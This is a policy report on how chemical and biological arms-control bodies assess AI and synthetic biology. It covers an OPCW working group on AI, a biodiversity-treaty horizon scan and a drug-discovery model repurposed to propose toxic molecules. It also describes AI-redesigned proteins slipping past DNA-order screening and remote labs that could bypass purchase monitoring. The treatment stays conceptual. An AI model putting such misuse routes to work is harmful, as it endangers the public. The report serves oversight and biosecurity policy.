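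Arias brought ten outside AI experts to the OPCW in April 2024. In May the board recommended a temporary working group, and in July Arias told the Executive Council that he would create one, which did not require a vote. In October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 states parties. According to the OPCW (2025), the conference stressed that every region should share in the benefits of AI. Many developing countries make a similar request in the BWC. The working group began work on 1 January 2025, seven months after the board's recommendation.

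The group had 15 members from 14 states parties, drawn from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member, chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif was vice-chair. The first full meeting lasted three days in April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The second was in late June in Shanghai, at an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). Mousannif chaired the last, held in September at the OPCW's own technology centre, because Müller-Buschbaum could not attend (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). Members also met online every two weeks from March to November.

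The group divided its work among four subgroups and heard 26 presentations, half from invited experts and three from OPCW staff who work on inspections and verification. The staff explained what the organisation needed and what it could not do, which probably kept the group from recommending tools that inspectors would not use.

| Subgroup | What it studied | One of its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and automation | Software that plans how to make a molecule; robotic and remote laboratories | Keep a list of companies that sell such software |
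| Data curation, protection and reliability | AI for the OPCW's own records | Use AI, with expert review, to process states' declarations |
| Data prediction and fusion | Predicting a molecule's properties; combining readings from several sensors | Develop AI models that help identify chemicals |
| Simulation and training | Virtual sites and incidents | Train inspectors in scenarios that AI helps to generate |

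Their leaders came from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides on the report, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The findings and recommendations also required consensus, but among the group's 15 members, specialists who did not speak for their governments.

### What the group found about misuse

Most of the group's discussion of misuse concerns how much skill a person needs to make a toxic chemical. A chemist traditionally had to work out a route to the substance, obtain the ingredients and equipment, and get the reactions to work. The last step depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain by fixing failed experiments. The United States made much the same point about biological weapons in Geneva in 2015.

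AI helps most directly with planning how to make a chemical. In retrosynthesis, a chemist starts from the target molecule and works backwards to simpler ingredients. Software trained on large collections of published reactions can now do this, proposing several steps with the reagents and conditions for each. In the OPCW report, the group concluded that such tools can lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the search for a workable route. Related models predict a molecule's toxicity. The group cited an experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

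The group paid close attention to laboratories that could carry out a proposed route. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the work at the provider's site. The group cited researchers at RAND, an American research institute, who had identified 15 organisations of this kind. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each new experiment based on the results of the last. Researchers use both to find drugs and materials faster, and universities without expensive equipment may gain the most.

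Someone who combined planning software with a remote laboratory could in principle design a complex molecule and have it made without touching the ingredients. This matters for the CWC because authorities often look for weapons work by tracking who buys certain chemicals and equipment. Here the laboratory would be the buyer, and its customer might never appear in the records. The group therefore warned that monitoring purchases may give incomplete information.

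The group qualified its conclusion with the words "in principle," and it is better read as a reason to investigate the danger than as a measurement of it. The group relied mainly on published research and expert presentations. Its chapter on synthesis does not estimate how much more likely AI makes a chemical attack, or describe a test of whether a commercial laboratory would accept a dangerous order. The members also noted that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. According to one review they cited, the safety and security concerns are manageable with clear human accountability and good cybersecurity.

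The group suggested signs of misuse that investigators could look for, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform, attempts to hide who is asking, or work on toxic substances without a plausible purpose. It wanted the OPCW to develop a list of such signs with experts from the states parties and to update it as the tools change. It also proposed that companies check who their customers are, screen requests for prohibited chemicals, and test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

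The OPCW would have difficulty getting evidence of misuse, because companies hold the records of what their customers ask and it has no right to inspect them. Some of the software is open source, so a user can run it on a private computer where no company sees the queries. The group recognised that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but saw a role for the organisation in talks on certification standards and in explaining the treaty to software developers, many of whom may never have heard of it.

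### Sixteen recommendations

Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools and staff. States send the OPCW declarations in several languages and formats. The group proposed a system to digitise and translate them and extract the relevant data for an expert to check. AI could then help find inconsistencies. The group also wanted the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, build a secure chatbot for its staff, and train inspectors with virtual equipment and simulated accidents. The other recommendations cover monitoring, contact with companies and scientists, and help for countries with less experience of AI, partly by pairing them with more experienced countries.

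None of the recommendations would require states to amend the treaty or its schedules. The general purpose criterion already covers poisons proposed by a computer, and the director-general can begin much of the other recommended work himself if he has the money. The list is therefore more practical than one that would need 193 governments to agree, but it largely leaves to others the hardest question, which is what governments should require of AI companies.

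The group suggested that the OPCW use AI to explore chemicals related to known warfare agents, including new ways to make agents from uncontrolled ingredients. Knowing about these in advance would help inspectors and laboratories prepare. But a collection of such results would also be an information hazard, because a theft or leak would expose the same knowledge to others. The OPCW already needs to protect sensitive information and has some experience of doing so. Arias told the council in March 2026 that the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the council's previous session.

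The group concluded that, given the pace of change, "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient", and its first recommendation was for the OPCW to continue monitoring AI. Staff could make periodic assessments, outside experts could meet, or the board could form small groups on particular subjects. The group did not choose among these options or set a timetable. The board had already asked for continued attention to AI in 2018 and 2023, and its workshop took place four years after the first request.

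The OPCW has some of the tools for more regular work. In 2025 its technology centre introduced an AI-supported horizon-scanning platform that follows scientific publications, patents and news. Its stated purpose is to find equipment and methods that the OPCW might use. Searching for new threats would require different questions and people with time to assess the results.

### The first responses

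CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026 and lists an 11 March press release in which the OPCW called it a "landmark". Arias presented the report to the Executive Council on 10 March, before the board had adopted it or he had endorsed it. He told states that it was online and that they should have it as a basis for discussion. The board's next session was not due until 5 to 8 May, so by putting the report online early he spared delegates a wait of at least two months.

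His own comments were favourable but brief. He called the report relevant and up to date on automated laboratories, data, governance and training, and hoped that states would find it useful. He had been more emphatic the previous June, writing in his reply to the board's spring session that AI and other enabling technologies were fundamentally reshaping synthetic biology and organic chemistry (OPCW, 2025).

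At the same council session, Britain's permanent representative, Rampling, used his *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* to welcome the board's recommendations on emerging technologies, but he did not single any out or promise to fund one. Most of his speech understandably dealt with actual reports of chemical weapons, involving Navalny, Ukraine, Sudan and Syria. Advice about what AI may make possible has to compete with those cases for the same diplomats' attention.

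Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the director-general and the states. This kept the group out of arguments over export controls or the regulation of AI companies, and it may have helped members from 14 countries agree. But someone still has to have those arguments, and a report that avoids them gives governments little help.

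### Staff, laboratories and money

The board works as it does partly because a large organisation, the OPCW, supports it. The board's secretary is on the OPCW's staff, and the organisation's interns and officials helped the AI group run its meetings. To learn how inspectors work, the group could ask people who had carried out inspections. The OPCW also has its own laboratory and a network of designated laboratories in member countries, so chemists can try out a better test for a toxin if the board recommends one. The BWC has none of these, only its small Implementation Support Unit.

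Laboratories also help to spread expertise beyond the richer countries. In January 2026 the OPCW's technology centre received the first participant in a fellowship on biotoxins for African member states, who was to spend six months there doing research and training on the job. A lecture at a BWC side event can describe the same methods but can't provide that practice. BWC states are considering temporary expert groups for their own proposed mechanism, and those groups too would need staff to find speakers, organise meetings and prepare drafts.

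Even the OPCW did not pay for everything from its regular budget. The European Union and the United States funded the AI group's activities, and China hosted the meeting in Shanghai. All three supported the same project, which is encouraging, but voluntary funding can stop when a donor's priorities change.

The regular budget is under strain as well. In 2025 late payments by member states forced the OPCW to draw 3 million euros from its working capital. Arias warned in March 2026 that higher travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing the year's 210 industry inspections. The same governments would have to pay for the data scientists the AI group wants.

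## The biodiversity treaty's horizon scan of synthetic biology

From July 2023 to February 2024, experts working for the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) searched all of synthetic biology for developments that could help or harm biodiversity. This is the only full cycle of horizon scanning that a treaty has run on the subject. When the parties met nine months later, they did not renew the scanning.

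Expert advice in the CBD passes through two meetings of governments. An expert group reports to the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice, an open meeting where government delegates negotiate a draft decision. The Conference of the Parties, which normally meets every two years, then adopts, changes or drops the draft. The United States, home to much of the biotechnology industry, never joined the treaty, so it can comment on the experts' work but cannot vote or block a decision.

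In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that they needed "broad and regular" horizon scanning of synthetic biology. They took four more years to arrange it, partly because the pandemic delayed their next conference. Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, reported that one party at the 2022 talks wanted to postpone the subject until the following conference. That party argued that an earlier expert group had never settled whether synthetic biology was a "new and emerging issue", the treaty's test for urgent scientific business. A few developed and developing countries supported the delay, and others objected.

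On 19 December 2022 the parties adopted decision 15/31, which set up the scan for one period between conferences. The scientific body would then review how well it had worked and advise on whether to extend it. The time limit may have made the decision easier to accept, but it also gave opponents an advantage later. Under the consensus rule, any party could end the scan by withholding its agreement to another round.

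### From 57 trends to five

Decision 15/31 set out four steps: gathering information, organising it, assessing it and reporting the results. It gave the assessment to a new Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group drawn from several disciplines. The group chose its method at a four-day meeting in July 2023, set priorities online in October, and met again from 29 January to 2 February 2024 to assess those priorities. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity described the process and results in *Synthetic biology* (2024), a note for the next meeting of the treaty's scientific body.

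| Stage | Number of items | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 54 | The secretariat drew on earlier expert work, submissions and an online forum |
| Full list | 57 | Members of the expert group added three |
| Shortlist | 37 | The secretariat compiled it after the experts' submissions |
| Priority list | 17 | The experts scored the shortlist |
| Detailed assessment | 5 | The experts stated their preferences among the 17 |

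The full list contained techniques, such as better DNA synthesis, and products, such as perfumes made by engineered microbes. It also included entries that were not technologies, such as changes in ethical standards and the adoption of the treaty's 2022 plan for biodiversity.

To cut the shortlist from 37 to 17, each expert gave every item a score from 1 to 1,000, considering its effect on the treaty's objectives, its relevance to the parties and its urgency. Adding up the raw scores would have given too much weight to experts who used the whole range. If one expert's scores ran from 100 to 900 and another's from 450 to 550, the first would have decided nearly everything. The group therefore converted each score to a z-score:

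z = (score − the expert's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that expert's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely an expert's scores are spread. If two experts both average 500 but have standard deviations of 200 and 20, an 800 from the first and a 530 from the second both become z-scores of +1.5, so they count equally. The group added up the z-scores for each item and put items with a positive total on the priority list.

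This is a sound way to combine opinions, but it only ranks items against one another. Each expert's z-scores add up to zero across the list, so some items had to fall below the cutoff even if every expert thought all 37 were serious. A list of 37 trivial items would also have produced a priority list. The method suited a group deciding how to spend a few days, but a delegate could not conclude from the result that the 17 priority developments had crossed some threshold of danger.

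The five items that the experts assessed in detail were:

- self-spreading vaccines for wildlife
- self-limiting insects, whose offspring die before adulthood
- engineered gene drives against disease-carrying insects and invasive species
- the use of AI and machine learning in synthetic biology
- the unequal participation of developing countries

The group ran out of time for the other twelve subjects. These included the two that would probably have interested BWC states most: the ability to recreate viruses from chemically made DNA, and the dual-use and biosecurity implications of synthetic biology. The secretariat released the information it had collected on the twelve, but delegates did not get the experts' judgement of it.

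Some of the five were already well developed. Companies and researchers had run field trials of self-limiting insects since 2010, and two varieties of mosquito were on sale in Brazil. Self-spreading vaccines were a better subject for an early warning. To make one, researchers put a piece of a dangerous microbe into a virus that passes easily between animals. In theory, a few treated bats could then immunise a whole colony against rabies. Teams in Britain and the United States were working on such vaccines for use in South America and West Africa, mostly using computer models or in early laboratory work.

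The experts worried that the carrier virus could evolve or infect other species, including humans, and that nobody could recall it after release. They found no reliable data for judging the risk. They recommended fully assessing the possible harm, creating a way to obtain the consent of affected communities, and checking whether the evidence could justify field tests. States received this advice before any release.

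### AI and the pace of regulation

In the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2024 note, the experts listed four uses of AI in synthetic biology: design tools, automated laboratories, language models that can help officials with regulatory texts and risk assessments, and products that combine living things with software. An example of the last is crops engineered to glow when they need attention, so that a computer can direct the farming. The secretariat issued the note eleven days after the experts' last meeting, and by then it needed a footnote because Google had renamed one of the chatbots they cited.

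The experts expected start-ups to bring newly designed proteins to market within three to five years. They put more ambitious uses, such as AI-designed circuits inside living hosts, more than ten years away. They wrote that turning a computer's design into a working product was still difficult and needed human expertise.

Many of the experts' concerns were specific to this treaty. Its parties have promised to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly, so a company that develops a drug from a country's plant may owe that country a share of the benefits. But a model that designs a new protein may have been trained on millions of DNA sequences, and the experts saw no easy way to trace the protein back to the countries where those sequences came from. They also pointed to a gap in the liability rules. A supplementary agreement under the treaty covers damage from living modified organisms,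 but not from non-living products such as synthetic proteins.

The scan's most general finding was that synthetic biology and related fields, AI in particular, were advancing faster than regulation, risk assessment, risk management and monitoring. It included no measurements of either pace, so the finding is best read as the shared opinion of people who follow the field. A reviewer objected that no application on the market, or ready for it, had outpaced the relevant rules and assessment methods. Both views could be right, because the reviewer was considering finished products, while a horizon scan is supposed to look at earlier stages of development.

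The experts proposed a further assessment of AI and a technical publication on it, and asked the parties to consider rules for data sets, large AI models and biological design tools. They said little about weapons. Their closing list of further topics includes military use, new pathogens and toxins, and the possibility that AI would let less skilled people make dangerous things, but they assessed none of these. The group had one week to cover five subjects, much less time than the OPCW's working group on AI, which had a year to study one.

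### What the reviewers thought

The secretariat invited comments on the scan and received 16 submissions, which it summarised in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthesis of peer review comments on the outcomes and methodology* (2024). Only six of the treaty's 196 parties replied: Australia, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The other ten submissions came from the United States and nine organisations, including an industry coalition and ETC Group, a long-standing critic of genetic engineering.

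Three parties and five organisations welcomed the results as a useful overview, while one party rejected the conclusions. Several respondents found the text unbalanced, with far more about possible harm than possible benefit. The wording on AI gives this criticism some support, since the experts recommended noting that AI "may have significant adverse impacts" on the treaty's aims but that it "could, in principle" have positive ones.

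Other reviewers doubted that the group had enough technical expertise, and one wanted citations for its claims. Some complained that the experts had not shown how AI software for designing proteins would lead to a loss of species. This criticism was fair, because the assessment lists disturbed soil microbes and lingering new proteins among the possible effects but doesn't give a case that connects either to the use of AI. A released protein could do the same damage whether a person or a program had designed it, so AI matters mainly because it could lead to more such proteins, sooner.

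The reviewers also disagreed about self-spreading vaccines. One expected the carrier virus to lose the added gene over time and so stop working as a vaccine rather than become more dangerous. Others considered the risk high because viruses evolve and little research exists. The group could have used specialists from the World Health Organization on this point, as one party suggested.

Some submissions blamed weaknesses in the results on the short schedule, but they differed on the remedy. Some wanted the experts to finish the remaining twelve topics, some supported a two-year cycle, and one view was that the process need not continue.

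### Precaution or capacity

The experts wanted a scan every two years. They had drafted a revised method that included a second round of scoring after discussion, a review of topics from earlier cycles, and outreach in more languages. The scientific body considered their report in Nairobi in May 2024, and the decision was up to the Conference of the Parties in Cali, Colombia.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted Decision 16/21 on 1 November 2024. It neither renewed nor abolished the horizon scan. In *COP16*, an article for Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called the decision "disappointingly hollow". They reported that some delegations had worked to end the process formally, and that assessment continued only on a smaller scale, through a new expert group. The parties also ordered a plan to help countries build their skills in synthetic biology,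 obtain the technology and share knowledge about it.

The scan did have some influence under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the Convention on Biological Diversity's additional agreement on living modified organisms. Its parties noted the experts' conclusions "where appropriate" in a decision on risk assessment.

Those who wanted regular scanning relied on the precautionary approach, which the treaty's parties take from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this approach, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking reasonable steps to prevent damage that could be serious or irreversible. Supporters of scanning see this as important for gene drives, because the engineered gene passes to more than half of an animal's offspring and can spread across borders. A country that objects to a neighbour's gene-drive mosquitoes cannot keep them out. The experts also noted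 that developers, mostly in rich countries, may test their organisms in poorer ones.

Third World Network added in 2026 that companies and others with an interest in the technology keep promoting unverified benefits, so governments need an independent assessment before they can decide for themselves. In a briefing for that year's talks, it asked the parties to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to consultants, and to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities.

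The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) argues for putting capacity first. The network believes that synthetic biology could help with many of the treaty's targets, but that many countries lack the training and technology to find out whether it would. It wanted the parties to strengthen the plan, adopt it and make it a priority. The network has an obvious interest in the outcome, but delay does cause harm. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, mostly young children in Africa, and a health ministry there may reasonably want its own scientists to be able to test a new method of control.

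Opponents of further scanning also feared that it would duplicate existing work. Gene drives, self-limiting insects and self-spreading vaccines all involve living modified organisms, so the Cartagena Protocol already provides for case-by-case risk assessment. But an assessment normally begins when a developer applies to release a particular organism, after spending years and a good deal of money on it. Regulators unfamiliar with the technology then have to learn about it quickly. A scan could give them more time, but only if it covered that technology, and this scan assessed five of 57 subjects.

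The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. A country needs trained biologists to assess a gene drive as well as to build one, and Third World Network accepted that there would be a plan, provided that it centred on assessment and regulation. Both sides also invoke the interests of developing countries. They disagree mainly about what the trained people should do first and who should look for developments that no country has yet asked about. National training alone would not ensure that anyone looks for these developments, because a small ministry that gains two biologists will understandably assign them to the applications already awaiting review.

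### Brackets in Nairobi and a decision in Yerevan

The new expert group met in May 2026, more than two years after the last one had finished. Its mandate again included the most recent developments in synthetic biology, but members said these were hard to analyse because it was unclear which applications qualified (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The earlier group had dealt with that problem by starting from a long list and scoring it. The new group compiled examples of current and potential benefits, but these were illustrations and did not come from an assessment.

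For the scientific body's meeting in July, delegates had a draft decision that proposed a further expert group and five areas of work:

- uses in conservation
- artificial cells, synthetic genomes and artificial biochemical pathways
- AI and computational biology
- the clean-up of pollution and waste
- the engineering of microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in soil, plants and animals

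The first group had no time to assess twelve topics, including conservation, clean-up and microbiomes. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB, 2026) asked for a sixth area on the social, economic and cultural effects on indigenous peoples and local communities.

The delegates also ran out of time. They adopted their recommendation on 1 August with much of the text in square brackets, which in UN drafting mark words that not everyone accepts. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) leaves open whether the parties would "adopt" the capacity-building plan or merely "take note of" it, and whether they would call it voluntary. The parties would either remind or urge one another to take a precautionary approach, with "and science-based" in brackets after it.

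The draft offered two opposing paragraphs on the expert group. One would set up a new group to work on subjects chosen from a shorter list: AI, conservation and methods for assessing the effects of synthetic biology. The other stated that a new group was "not necessary" at present. Every mention of horizon scanning in the main text was in brackets, as was a sentence expressing regret that there was no clear method for identifying new developments. The first expert group had submitted a revised method two years earlier.

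One substantial request, which had no brackets, was for the secretariat to review all the treaty's work on synthetic biology since 2010 for gaps and overlaps. The secretariat would also map the work of other organisations, such as the OPCW and the BWC's secretariat. Both sides could accept this, probably because a review would not commit them to more or less scanning.

In August, a second meeting of governments, on how countries carry out the treaty, discussed how to put the plan into practice. Third World Network found those talks somewhat less contentious. The parties still had to combine the two texts and agree on the bracketed passages at their conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October.

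The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), a press release of 31 October, lists synthetic biology among the scientific topics on which the conference adopted decisions. It does not give the terms of the synthetic biology decision or mention horizon scanning.

The August draft limited what the parties were likely to agree to. Even the paragraph most favourable to assessment proposed a group to study a few named subjects rather than another search of the whole field. Under that version, the group would have met at least once before the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. The review of past work was due in time for the following conference. If the usual two-year interval holds, the parties would discuss their options for future work in 2030, twelve years after they first agreed that regular scanning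 was needed.

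## A drug-discovery company's warning about AI-designed toxic chemicals

In 2020 the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference series on chemistry, biology and arms control, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse its software. The company, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, used AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the scientists' reaction to the question: "The thought had never previously struck us".

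Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tested whether the software could propose poisons as readily as medicines. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the two men were uncomfortable with the result and wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not narrow down the list, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

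The OPCW's scientific board had already been interested in AI for years. But the people who could run this test worked for a company with no connection to the treaty, and they ran it only because someone invited them to give a talk.

### How the conference works

Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs the conference series with a security studies centre at the university ETH Zurich. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support the series. The first conference took place in 2014, and they are usually held every two years.

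The organisers describe their approach in Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues' *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022). They look for research that could affect the two weapons treaties and invite the people doing it to speak, from university scientists to employees of start-ups and multinational companies. The audience also includes government officials who work on chemical and biological weapons. Speakers often begin to think about misuse only when they are invited, as the Raleigh company did.

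Conference participants also return to old subjects. Early participants worried that 3D printing would let people get around export controls by making weapons equipment themselves. Brackmann and colleagues report that the technology has not developed as those participants feared. Diplomats who read a warning once in a newspaper rarely see it corrected in this way.

Participation is by invitation only, as Spiez Laboratory (2024) announced for the sixth conference. The organisers can therefore choose people who know a subject well, but a government that is not invited cannot answer them and has to rely on the published reports. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* lists a report of 41 to 48 pages for each of the first five conferences. According to Schmidt and Mogl's slides, *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*, the laboratory alone is responsible for the content, which does not represent an official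 Swiss position. This lets the laboratory write what it thinks, but no government has to raise the findings with other states.

The reports reach the OPCW fairly directly. Spiez is one of the organisation's designated laboratories, and Director-General Fernando Arias told the 2022 conference that the series continued discussions begun in his scientific board more than ten years earlier (OPCW, 2022). The laboratory's staff also brief diplomats in The Hague. *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018* (Mogl and Schmidt, 2018) presented that September's findings at Science for Diplomats, a session during the CWC Review Conference ten weeks later.

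The BWC had no scientific board to receive the reports. Brackmann and colleagues wrote that its review of new science depended entirely on the initiative of individual states. Switzerland is well placed to take that initiative because the laboratory advises Swiss delegations in disarmament talks (Spiez Laboratory's *NBC arms control*). But if Switzerland chose not to raise a finding in Geneva, another government would have to notice it.

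### From Spiez to The Hague

The company presented its experiment at the fourth conference, in September 2021. Ekins and Urbina then wrote it up with two specialists in weapons control, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that they first sent the article to *Science*, which rejected it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022.

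According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, publication took five months, and the journal then released the article by accident before telling Ekins and his co-authors. They found out when blogs picked it up, so they had no chance to prepare reporters for a subject that was easy to sensationalise. Many outlets took an interest, including the *Economist*, the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post*. Ekins thought the article probably got more attention because it appeared during Russia's war in Ukraine, when people were already worried about chemical weapons.

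Officials responded quickly. The slides record contact with the White House's science office and National Security Council that month. In June Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. In August a US defence agency sent an invitation. The slides also list a telephone call from the FBI.

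The warning reached the CWC's advisers on 16 and 17 June 2022, nine months after the conference, when the OPCW's board held a workshop on AI with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, the world body for chemists. Ekins was the first invited speaker. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 of the board's 25 members as participants, so most of the treaty's official scientific advisers could question him. In September, Arias told that year's conference at Spiez that the board was examining AI-assisted chemistry.

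The experiment took longer to appear in treaty documents. The OPCW's working group on AI cited it in its March 2026 report, four and a half years after the talk. The board was already interested in AI before the experiment, so it is hard to say how much of the OPCW's work on AI the experiment caused. But it gave board members a concrete case to discuss.

On the biological side, the link was mainly through Invernizzi, who was a vice-chair at a February 2024 meeting on AI, held as a trial of a scientific advisory body for the BWC (IAP, 2024).

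The article recommended little to the members of either treaty, and nothing that a diplomat could have proposed at a meeting. According to a summary by King's College London, its recommendations were mostly for companies, universities, conferences and funders. They included better ethics training, more control over who can use a model, and a hotline for reporting suspicious work.

### What a list of molecules proves

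Critics replied that making a weapon takes much more than a list of predicted molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulating the software could be premature until someone showed that it would help to develop weapons.

The chemist Marc-Michael Blum made the fullest case, first in the same journal in June 2022 and later in his section of Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025). He argues that existing chemical weapons are already toxic enough and that chemists know how to make them. An attacker who wanted a new one would have to find a way to produce it, test it and turn it into a usable weapon, all in secret. Blum notes that even the Cold War powers,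 with large budgets and many chemists, produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities.

Groups without state support have struggled even with old poisons. Blum describes an Islamic State supporter in Germany who made a small amount of ricin in 2018 with online help. Police arrested him before he could use it, but little of the toxin would probably have survived the explosion he planned, a problem that better chemistry would not have solved.

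Blum criticised Vijay Pande, an American biotechnology investor, for dismissing the danger. Pande had said that it is easy for a molecule to be toxic and that AI designing such molecules was nothing new or scary. Blum answered that toxicity is relative, and that a usable weapon needs exceptionally high toxicity and the right physical properties. He was more concerned about AI that could guide an unskilled person through existing methods, or help a government hide weapons work inside a drug company.

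Connor Coley, who develops chemistry software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a similar caution at the OPCW's workshop in 2022, saying the concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". A model's predictions can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those it learned from, and he added that software for planning how to make a molecule still had trouble with nerve agents. Four years later the OPCW's working group concluded that such software can lower the technical barriers, so his point about planning now looks weaker than Blum's point about turning a chemical into a weapon.

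*A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) appeared as a reply in the same journal on 12 July 2022. Ekins had already answered the commentators who saw little value in molecules that nobody had made. The software had rediscovered a known nerve agent and its close relatives, and he regarded this as validation and as the place to stop. The team wanted other companies to consider misuse, and he readily called the work "incredibly preliminary".

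This is a reasonable answer. The rediscovery shows that the software could find at least some molecules that really are deadly, but it leaves open how many of the other 40,000 are, and whether anyone could make them. The critics had good reason to want more evidence, but the most direct way to get it would have been to make and test new poisons, and the company was right not to do that.

### How much to tell every state

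An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information helps someone cause harm. Saying only that software can propose poisons helps an attacker very little, but it also leaves other scientists with very little to check. Publishing the data and settings would let them test the claim, but would also let anyone else repeat the work. Publishing the list of molecules would be more dangerous still, because an attacker would not need to repeat the work.

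The paper presented the claim and an outline of the work but none of the new molecules. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the text before submission. The submitted draft already omitted some details, and the editor and reviewers cut more. People later emailed Ekins to ask for the molecules, and he refused. In his slides he still asks whether the paper should have been published at all, although it made more people pay attention to misuse.

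Blum points out that keeping the data secret also prevented anyone else from studying how toxic the molecules really were. A government laboratory could perhaps have examined a few of them, since the CWC allows research on protection against chemical weapons. But a short list of molecules confirmed to be toxic would have been more dangerous than the many untested predictions.

Such a hazard is harder to manage at a treaty meeting. The organisers at Spiez choose their audience, and a journal can remove a paragraph. But a BWC meeting is open to every state party, including some that suspect others of weapons work, and a state cannot submit an official paper to only the delegations it trusts. A speaker must therefore either share the details with everyone or ask delegates to trust her without them. Those who already see such warnings as a pretext for export controls have a reason to refuse.

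Governments can share more in a smaller group such as the Australia Group, which heard from Ekins within three months of publication. But most BWC members, including the countries that complain about export controls, do not belong to it. If the evidence for a new control is available only within the group, those countries will find the control hard to accept.

Delegates often don't need the most dangerous details. To decide whether export controls should change, they need to know whether a technique works, how much skill it takes and how sure the experts are. An adviser can tell them all of this without naming a molecule, but they will believe her only if they trust whoever has seen the evidence.

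### Fixing the problem before publishing it

Researchers at Microsoft faced a similar choice in 2023. While preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. Horvitz, Wittmann and their colleagues described the weakness in *Science* two years later.

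The researchers disclosed the problem in stages. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates their first technical report to 27 October 2023. They then worked with the companies and developers responsible for screening, who tested their software and deployed improvements. The paper appeared on 2 October 2025. Some of the people best able to fix the problem co-wrote the paper, including a vice-president of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience who also chaired an international consortium of such companies.

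The improved software still missed a few percent of the sequences that mattered most, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The research team therefore restricted access to its data as well. Other researchers must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) for the most sensitive parts, such as the redesigned toxin sequences. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, although IBBIS's technical lead co-wrote the research paper.

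This was an improvement on 2022, because a scientist with a good reason can now check the evidence. But IBBIS has to decide which reasons are good, and if it turned down an applicant from a country that already distrusts export controls, that country's diplomats might well object that a private organisation had decided what their scientists could know. The delay also meant that a BWC delegate without a private briefing could not have read about the weakness until nearly two years after its discovery.

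The delay was justified in this case because a few companies could install a fix. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did not have that option because many companies use similar software, some of it is open source, and an update cannot stop a determined user from using it to design poisons. A software update also could not have helped the scientists who warned in 2024 about mirror life, bacteria that nobody has yet built.

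## The scientists' warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they don't fit the same other molecules, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. Chemists call this handedness chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life in which all these molecules are reversed. The simplest example would probably be a mirror bacterium.

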